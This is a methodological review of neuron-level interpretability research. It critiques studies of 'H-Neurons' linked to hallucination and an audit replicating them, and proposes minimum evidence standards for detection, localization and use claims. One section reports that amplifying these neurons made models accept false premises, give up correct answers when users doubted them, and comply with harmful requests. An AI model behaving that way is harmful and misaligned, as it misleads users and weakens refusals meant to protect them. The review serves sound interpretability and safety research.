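Gao and colleagues studied six chat models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and named the neurons they found H-Neurons. They make three claims: H-Neurons predict whether an answer is false, changing them changes how readily the model complies with users, and they form during pre-training rather than later fine-tuning. They found the neurons in five steps:

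1. Ask the model each trivia question ten times. Keep 1,000 questions that it always answers correctly and 1,000 that it always answers with a false statement, without refusing.
2. Mark the tokens that contain the answer itself, such as a name, with the help of another model.
3. Compute how much each feedforward neuron contributes to its block's output, averaged over the answer tokens and, separately, over the other tokens.
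4. Train an L1 probe to separate the answer tokens of false answers from those of true answers and from the other tokens of both. (The paper's formula gives the label 1 to true answers, but the text makes clear that false answers should get it.)
5. Keep the neurons with positive weights, which raise the probe's score for "false".

The contribution of neuron $j$ in step 3 is

$$c_j = \frac{\lVert a_j w_j \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert},$$

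where $a_j$ is its activation, $w_j$ its output weights and $h$ the output of the whole block. This score ignores direction. If two neurons push the output by 3 units in opposite directions and all the others add up to 1 unit, each of the two scores 3, although together they change nothing.

Gao and colleagues chose the penalty strength that maximized the sum of the probe's accuracy on held-out answers and the model's trivia accuracy with the selected neurons suppressed. Because trivia accuracy under suppression helped determine which neurons count as H-Neurons, a high score on that measure isn't independent evidence that those neurons are specific to hallucination.

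On three sets of real questions, H-Neurons beat an equal number of random neurons by 7 to 20 points in every model. The results were less consistent on questions about invented things, such as a medicine that doesn't exist, where the H-Neurons of Llama 3.1 8B reached 43.1% and random neurons reached 50.6%.

To test whether the models use these neurons, Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activations by a factor between 0 and 3. They measured how often each model accepted a false premise, followed a misleading text, gave up a correct answer when the user doubted it, and complied with a harmful request. All four rates generally rose with the factor, though not always steadily. Gemma 3 4B, for example, gave up correct answers more often at first and then less often as the factor grew.

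The paper describes a random-neuron baseline for detection but none for these interventions. Tripling the activations of any set of neurons might weaken a model's refusals. General damage is a less likely explanation because four different rates rise together, but only a comparison with random neurons scaled in the same way could rule it out.

### The audit and its five diagnostics

Cavus and colleagues ran a similar procedure on Gemma 3 4B and on MedGemma 4B, a medical model from the same family that also has 348,160 feedforward neurons. They used 2,000 questions from each of three sets: TriviaQA (general knowledge), BioASQ (biomedicine) and NQ-Open (open-domain questions from the web). They also generated ten answers per question, but kept a question only if all ten were right or none was.

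They fixed the penalty's strength in advance and kept every neuron with a nonzero weight, including negative ones. This gave 9, 8 and 4 neurons for Gemma on the three sets. Gao and colleagues report 0.1 per thousand of the same model's neurons, or about 35.

For each diagnostic, the table lists the result that would raise a concern and the findings. Cells with three values are for Gemma on TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open, in that order. The TriviaQA list has ten neurons here because the diagnostics come from a second run.

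| Diagnostic | Purpose | Concern if | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Find out whether the L1 penalty chose among similar neurons | More than about 30% of the selected neurons correlate above 0.7 with an unselected one | 7 of 10, 8 of 8, 4 of 4 |
| Bootstrap stability | Find out how far the list depends on the sample | Average Jaccard overlap between resamples is below 0.7 | 0.47, 0.69, 0.45 |
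| L1 against L2 | Find out how far the list depends on the penalty | The top of an equally long L2 list contains fewer than half of the L1 neurons | 10%, 25%, 0% |
| Intervention with a control | Compare the effect of the selected neurons with that of random neurons from the same layers | No significant effect | p < 0.001 (Gemma, TriviaQA), p = 0.026 (MedGemma, BioASQ) |
| Overlap across datasets and models | Find out whether the same neurons recur | Average Jaccard overlap is at or near zero | 0.29 (TriviaQA and BioASQ), 0.08 (TriviaQA and NQ-Open), 0 (BioASQ and NQ-Open) |

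No neuron is on all three of Gemma's lists. Cavus and colleagues conclude that detection holds, that the neurons have a larger causal effect than random neurons, and that the hallucination signal isn't found only in them. Their data support some of these conclusions better than others.

### Detection replicates at about the original level

The probes for Gemma reached an AUROC of 0.811 on TriviaQA, 0.974 on BioASQ and 0.628 on NQ-Open, and those for MedGemma reached 0.735, 0.955 and 0.612. Cavus and colleagues write that their margins exceed the original margins on TriviaQA and BioASQ. But they measured AUROC against a baseline of guessing, while Gao and colleagues measured accuracy against a much stronger baseline of random neurons.

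The original margins that Cavus and colleagues quote (14.9, 15.0 and 11.0 points) also exactly match Gao and colleagues' results for Gemma 3 4B, although Cavus and colleagues attribute them to a different model family. This allows a closer comparison, because both teams trained a probe on TriviaQA and tested it on all three sets. The audit reports balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on true and on false answers. The original plain accuracies are comparable to it because the original test sets had equal numbers of true and false answers.

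| Accuracy on Gemma 3 4B, % | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-Neurons, original study | 76.9 | 71.0 | 70.7 |
| Random neurons, original study | 62.0 | 56.0 | 59.7 |
| Selected neurons, audit | 71.2 | 78.1 | 65.3 |

The audit's probe uses about a quarter as many neurons as the original probe and does better on one set and worse on two, so detection replicates at about the original level. The audit doesn't include a detection score for random neurons, so the evidence for how much the ranking itself contributes still comes from the original study.

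The probe trained on BioASQ had an AUROC of 0.969 on BioASQ but only 0.626 on TriviaQA and 0.646 on NQ-Open, and its balanced accuracy on both of the other sets was 50%, the same as guessing. It may have learned something particular to BioASQ, such as which types of biomedical question the model tends to get wrong. A control task for question type could test this.

### How far the diagnostics rule out localization

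The correlation diagnostic flags selected neurons that resemble unselected ones, but a correlated neuron isn't always a substitute, as the noise-cancelling neuron in the tense example shows. A correlation of 0.7 means two neurons share only about half of their variance. The audit also doesn't include a count of how many of the other 348,150 or so neurons have a partner above 0.7. If nearly all of them do, a random list would give a result similar to 19 of 22.

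A more direct test is to delete the selected neurons, train a new probe on the rest, and compare its accuracy with the original probe's. If Gemma's AUROC on TriviaQA stayed near 0.81 without its nine neurons, the signal would not be only in those neurons, whatever their correlations. Donnelly and Roegiest did this for the sentiment neuron and lost almost no accuracy. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Cavus and colleagues report such a test.

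The bootstrap threshold of 0.7 is stricter for short lists. Two lists of ten neurons that share eight have a Jaccard overlap of 0.67 and just miss it. Two lists of four must be identical to pass, because sharing three gives an overlap of only 0.60. In the results, two resamples share about six of ten neurons on TriviaQA, six or seven of eight on BioASQ, and two or three of four on NQ-Open. With hundreds of thousands of candidates, random lists would share none, so the procedure finds something stable. Still, roughly a third of the neurons named in a single run on TriviaQA would probably be missing from the next run.

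Comparing L1 with L2 rankings will almost always raise a concern, because an L2 penalty spreads weight over correlated neurons. A neuron that ranks first under L1 can easily fall below tenth place among 348,160 under L2. Even for parts of speech in BERT, the L2 lists of Fan and colleagues would have failed the 50% threshold against every other method. Reporting each L1 neuron's rank in the L2 list would distinguish a neuron that came 12th from one that came 100,000th.

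Cavus and colleagues compared the overlap across datasets with random selection. TriviaQA and BioASQ share four neurons, while two random lists of this size would share 0.0002 on average, which gives a p-value of about $10^{-17}$. This null hypothesis is too easy to reject, because any tendency of the probe to favour certain neurons, such as those with widely varying contributions, would produce more overlap than random selection. The overlap between resamples of one dataset is a more useful reference. It is 0.47 for TriviaQA, compared with 0.29 between TriviaQA and BioASQ, so much of the disagreement between the two datasets could come from the instability of each list.

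Neuron 4146 in layer 16 is on Gemma's lists for TriviaQA and BioASQ and on MedGemma's list for BioASQ. Cavus and colleagues propose it as a target for later experiments but didn't ablate it alone. However, the positive transfer between probes with different neurons suggests that the signal is spread over many neurons. The NQ-Open probe detects false answers on BioASQ with an AUROC of 0.809, even though its four neurons include none of BioASQ's eight.

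Cavus and colleagues call their thresholds "empirical guidelines" and recommend that other researchers develop better ones. But the conclusion that the signal isn't confined to one unique set of neurons doesn't depend on the exact thresholds. Lists that change between samples and share at most a quarter of their neurons across penalties can't establish that only the listed neurons hold the signal.

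### The intervention against its random control

The audit's evidence that the model uses the selected neurons is weaker than its summary suggests. Cavus and colleagues zeroed or doubled these neurons' activations and measured the model's accuracy on 500 questions per condition, with five random seeds. The table gives the accuracies.

| Model and questions | Untouched | Selected neurons at zero | Selected neurons doubled | Random neurons |
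|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 0.496 | 0.472 | 0.490 | 0.482 |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 0.486 | 0.477 | 0.467 | 0.504 |

On TriviaQA, the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, and random neurons from the same layers lowered it by 1.4, more than half as much. On BioASQ, the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, while the random neurons raised it by 1.8, a change twice as large in the opposite direction.

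The p-values don't settle the matter because they come from a comparison of the selected neurons at zero with the untouched model. Cavus and colleagues used McNemar's test, which considers only the questions whose result changes. If $b$ questions go from right to wrong and $c$ from wrong to right, the statistic is

$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c},$$

and values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. Suppose the five runs on TriviaQA give 2,500 results. A loss of 2.4 points could mean that 90 go wrong and 30 go right, which gives $60^2/120 = 30$ and a tiny p-value. A loss of 1.4 points from random neurons could mean 80 and 45, which gives $35^2/125 = 9.8$ and a p-value of about 0.002. (The counts are made up, but the net losses match the reported accuracies.) Random neurons could thus pass the same test, so passing it shows only that zeroing the selected neurons has some effect.

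A test of the actual claim would compare the selected neurons with many random sets. The test could draw 200 random sets that match the selected set's number of neurons in each layer, zero out the neurons in each, and count how many sets lower accuracy by at least 2.4 points. If none do, the p-value is about 1/201, or 0.005. The audit gives a single random average without a spread, which can't show whether a one-point difference is unusual.

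The direction of the effect is also hard to interpret. If the neurons drove false answers, suppressing them should turn some false answers into correct ones or refusals. But the audit's automatic judge counts refusals as incorrect, so accuracy doesn't change when a false answer becomes a refusal, and it falls when a correct answer becomes one. Counting correct answers, false answers and refusals separately would solve this.

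Gao and colleagues treated a loss of trivia accuracy as damage and chose their penalty to avoid it, whereas Cavus and colleagues treated the same kind of loss as confirmation of a causal role. The audit also kept neurons with negative weights, so some of the zeroed neurons may support true answers. Cavus and colleagues didn't repeat the four compliance tests, so no second group has tested the original claim about use. They also didn't check whether the interventions harm the model's general abilities, which they name as the most important next step.

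### Starting from a neuron

Gao et al. and Cavus et al. started from a concept, hallucination, and looked for its neurons. Other researchers start from a neuron and test a proposed description of what it responds to. Both approaches are incomplete, because the best neuron for detecting hallucination may also fire on many unrelated things, and a neuron that fires only on the names of months may be one of hundreds that do.

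*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) proposed separate tests for what a neuron responds to and what the model uses it for. Huang and colleagues applied the tests to GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. Bills and colleagues had used GPT-4 to write descriptions of 300,000 of its neurons, along with scores for how well each description fits. Huang and colleagues sampled 300 of the 1,700 neurons whose descriptions scored at least 0.8.

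Their observational test treats a description as a prediction that the neuron fires on all matching text and no other text. Precision is the share of matching examples on which the neuron fires, and recall is the share of its firings that match the description. The descriptions averaged a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50. One neuron, which GPT-4 had described as responding to days of the week, fired in a sentence about Wednesday but not in one about Thursday.

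GPT-4's high scores were almost unrelated to these results (a correlation of −0.1 with F1). Huang and colleagues explain this with the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is described as firing on "the years 2000 and 2001". GPT-4's score uses ten texts, the five that activate the neuron most and five random ones. If "2001" occurs in one text in a thousand, the chance that any of the five random texts contains it is about 0.5%, so the score almost never reflects the error, though testing the neuron directly on "2001" would reveal it.

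One intervention test uses tasks in which the answer depends on the concept. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model should continue with 2024. The neurons' values are then replaced with those they have when the prompt is "The year after 2000 is". If the neurons encode the year, the model should now continue with 2001. The score is the share of such prompt pairs in which the output changes as expected, computed for the top K% of neurons in a ranking.

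On most tasks, neurons that Huang and colleagues chose by GPT-4's descriptions did no better than random neurons. A simple baseline, which ranks neurons by high activation on the concept's words and low activation on other words, did far better. This baseline is close to a mean-difference ranking. In the first layer, its top 20% of neurons accounted for 80% of the effect. This is useful support for Antverg and Belinkov's result, because copying activations between real prompts avoids the possible bias of translation. However, Huang and colleagues didn't test a probe-weight ranking, and they found no task on which changing one neuron was enough.

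Testing a description also requires a suitable metric. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compares 18 metrics that researchers use to match neurons with concepts. Its example is a neuron that fires on pets, with six test images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The table gives three metrics for four possible descriptions. IoU is the overlap between the images on which the neuron fires and those that match the description.

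| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a neuron that fires on pets, recall can't distinguish the label "pet" from the broader "animal", and precision can't distinguish it from the narrower "dog". Oikarinen and colleagues test metrics for these failures with two checks. One removes half of a concept's labels at random, and the other adds random labels until the concept is twice as common. A good metric's score should fall in both cases. They required a drop of more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons, and only correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve) passed both checks.

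Mean activation difference failed because it barely changes when a rare concept loses labels. Suppose a neuron has activation 1 on the 1,000 images that contain a concept and 0 on the other 999,000. With complete labels, the difference is 1. If half of the concept's labels are missing, the mean over unlabelled images rises only to 0.0005, so the difference is still 0.9995, while IoU falls from 1 to 0.5. This failure matters when choosing a description for a given neuron, but less for the mean-difference ranking, which keeps the concept fixed and compares neurons.

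AUROC failed too because it doesn't depend on how common the positive class is, and this also affects hallucination detectors. Gao and colleagues' probe for Gemma is right 76.9% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of true and false answers. If its error rate is the same on true and false answers, and 5% of a deployed model's answers are false, only about 15% of the answers it flags will be false. Accuracy on balanced data doesn't show this either, so a detection claim should also give precision at a realistic frequency of whatever is being detected.

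A metric can pass the sanity checks and still be inaccurate, so Oikarinen and colleagues also tested neurons whose function they knew, such as the output neurons of image classifiers. Correlation was best at ranking correct descriptions above incorrect ones, with an average score of 0.88 out of 1, while mean activation difference scored 0.70.

### Sampling error in a neuron's label

A good metric can still pick the wrong concept if the test set is small. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derived limits on this error for vision models. If one compares a neuron with $|C|$ candidate concepts on $n$ independently drawn images and scores each by accuracy, then with probability $1-\delta$ every measured score lies within

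$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true value. With 1,000 concepts, 10,000 images and $\delta = 0.05$, $r$ is about 0.023. The concept that scores best on the test set is then at most $2r$, or about 0.046, worse than the truly best one.

For AUROC, one divides by $\rho(1-\rho)$ inside the root, where $\rho$ is the concept's frequency in the test set. If the concept occurs in one image in a thousand, $r$ rises to about 0.73 and the guarantee is useless. For IoU, the sample includes only images on which the neuron fires or the concept appears. With 500 such images, $r$ is about 0.10.

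Accuracy has the tightest guarantee of the metrics Yan and colleagues analysed, but it failed both sanity checks by Oikarinen and colleagues. A concept that never appears scores 99% accuracy for a neuron that fires on 1% of images. One can therefore estimate accuracy precisely without learning much about the neuron.

The same reasoning gives a rough limit for the opposite task of scoring every neuron for one concept, because the proof needs only a finite list of candidates. For a ranking of Gemma's 348,160 neurons by their individual AUROCs on 1,000 true and 1,000 false answers, the formula gives $r \approx 0.13$, so the order of two neurons with measured AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.65 is uncertain. Reducing $r$ to 0.02 would take about 82,000 answers. These limits are worst cases and don't cover probe weights, which depend on the other neurons in the probe.

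Yan and colleagues also quantify stability by repeating the labelling on bootstrap resamples of the test set. This gives a set of possible concepts that contains the true one with a chosen probability. Naming a neuron with fifteen possible concepts requires more data. But the guarantee covers only chance variation in sampling, so it doesn't help distinguish properties that always occur together. In one of their examples, a neuron in a chest X-ray model seems to detect cloudy lungs but responds to markings that a particular hospital puts on its images.

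### Starting from a concept, with a unit of noise

Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, starts from a concept, as the studies of hallucination do, but trains no probe. The method aims to make a neuron ranking repeatable by fixing in advance which prompts count as examples. For the Python `for` loop, a program generates three sets:

- Set A contains real loops, with variable names, nesting and surrounding code drawn at the rates of a public collection of Python files.
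- Set B contains the word "for" in other roles, for example inside a string or a comment, in similar surroundings.
- Set C contains ordinary code and gives each neuron's usual mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$ at each kind of position.

A neuron's score is the average of $(x-\mu_0)/\sigma_0$ over set A minus its average over set B, where $x$ is the neuron's activation. This is in effect a standardized mean difference. Subtracting set B removes the response to the word itself, and dividing by $\sigma_0$ removes the dependence on units. To measure sampling error, Wilam generates the sets twice and uses the distance between the two resulting profiles as the unit of noise.

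Wilam runs nine checks before using a profile, and two of them can block its use. One shuffles the labels of sets A and B, and the other compares two halves of the same set, so neither should produce a real profile. For all 31 constructs he tested in OpenCoder-1.5B, a model for writing code, the real profile was at least six times as large as the 95th percentile of these null profiles. The other seven checks only restrict the conclusions. One of them showed that changing the mix of surrounding code moved a typical profile by 2.34 noise units, so a list of neurons for `for` loops depends more on the type of code in the examples than on which examples are randomly drawn. A study that samples a single corpus can't detect this.

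Wilam then set the top 5% of neurons for each construct to zero and compared the damage with that from zeroing 200 random sets of equal size. At the end of training, for 14 of 16 constructs, zeroing the top neurons raised the loss at positions where the construct's grammar determines the next token by more than zeroing the random sets did on average. However, a construct's top neurons tend to rank high for many constructs, so removing them might harm the model's coding in general. Zeroing the top neurons of a different construct would be a stricter and more relevant control.

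The study also confirms that probe accuracy can be uninformative about neuron rankings. Linear probes separated sets A and B with a median accuracy of 65% in an untrained copy of the network and 99.8% at the first trained checkpoint. Accuracy could barely rise after that, but the highest-scoring neurons kept changing.

### Starting from a change in behaviour

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) started from an intervention that changes a model's answer, rather than from a neuron or a concept. He asked how many of the changed neurons were necessary and whether changing others could have had the same effect. He limited each group to 12 feedforward neurons, few enough to measure the effect of all 4,096 subsets.

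In one experiment, Qwen3-0.6B chose between two options for a country's capital. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero lowered the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The effect held for reworded and new questions. By the usual standard, these results show that the model uses the selected neurons to answer questions about capitals.

Yavuz then replaced the neurons' values with their values on other capital questions, and nothing changed. The activations were nearly the same for every question, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation of 0.12. Setting such a neuron to zero removes a constant the model depends on, but the neuron holds no visible information about Paris or Stockholm. This is a serious problem for interventions that multiply activations by 0 or 2, including those in both studies of hallucination neurons.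 Replacing the values on a false answer with values from true answers would better test whether these neurons carry information about truth.

In another experiment, Yavuz used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*?" The model has to identify Simba before it can answer "Scar". Copying the values of 12 neurons from the question "Who is the main character of *The Lion King*?" made the models prefer "Simba". This kind of change occurred in 28 of 32 cases across three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Copying the values of random neurons never caused it.

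The full group was rarely necessary. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest sufficient subset had 4, 8 or 7 neurons, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common were each sufficient. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases when the model had only a small preference for the right answer, and in 4 of the 13 when it had a larger one. Yavuz chose the dividing line between small and larger preferences after seeing some of the results. A claim that certain neurons are necessary therefore also depends on how close the model already was to changing its answer.

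These counts probably understate the number of alternatives, because Yavuz searched only within the 12 selected neurons. But values from an unrelated two-step question also substantially lowered the preference for the right answer, so some of the effect came from disruption rather than information about Simba. He recommends reporting a control with values from other inputs, the sizes of all sufficient subsets, and the model's preference before the intervention. For the audit's nine neurons on TriviaQA, testing every subset would mean trying only 512 combinations.

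### Minimum evidence for each kind of claim

The table combines these proposals with the tests from earlier sections. We selected them based on which errors we judged most likely. A description of a single neuron also needs the observational test, with a metric that passes both sanity checks.

| Claim | Minimum tests | Controls | Numbers to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection: the neurons predict the property | Accuracy on new data, including data from another source | The same classifier on many random sets of equal size from the same layers; a control task for the likely shortcuts | Accuracy of the chosen and the random neurons at several small set sizes; precision at a realistic frequency |
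| Localization: the property resides in these neurons and not in others | Retraining the probe without the neurons; repeating the selection on new samples, with another penalty and with a different kind of ranking | Overlap expected by chance; overlap between two samples of the same data; the share of unselected neurons with equally close correlates | Accuracy that remains without the neurons; Jaccard overlap with list length and number of candidates; how often each neuron recurs |
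| Use: the model relies on the neurons for the property | Interventions at several strengths that count intended and unintended changes separately | Many random sets from the same layers, moved equally far; values copied from other inputs; performance on unrelated tasks | Effect next to the full range of random effects; sizes of sufficient subsets; the model's preference before the intervention; side effects |
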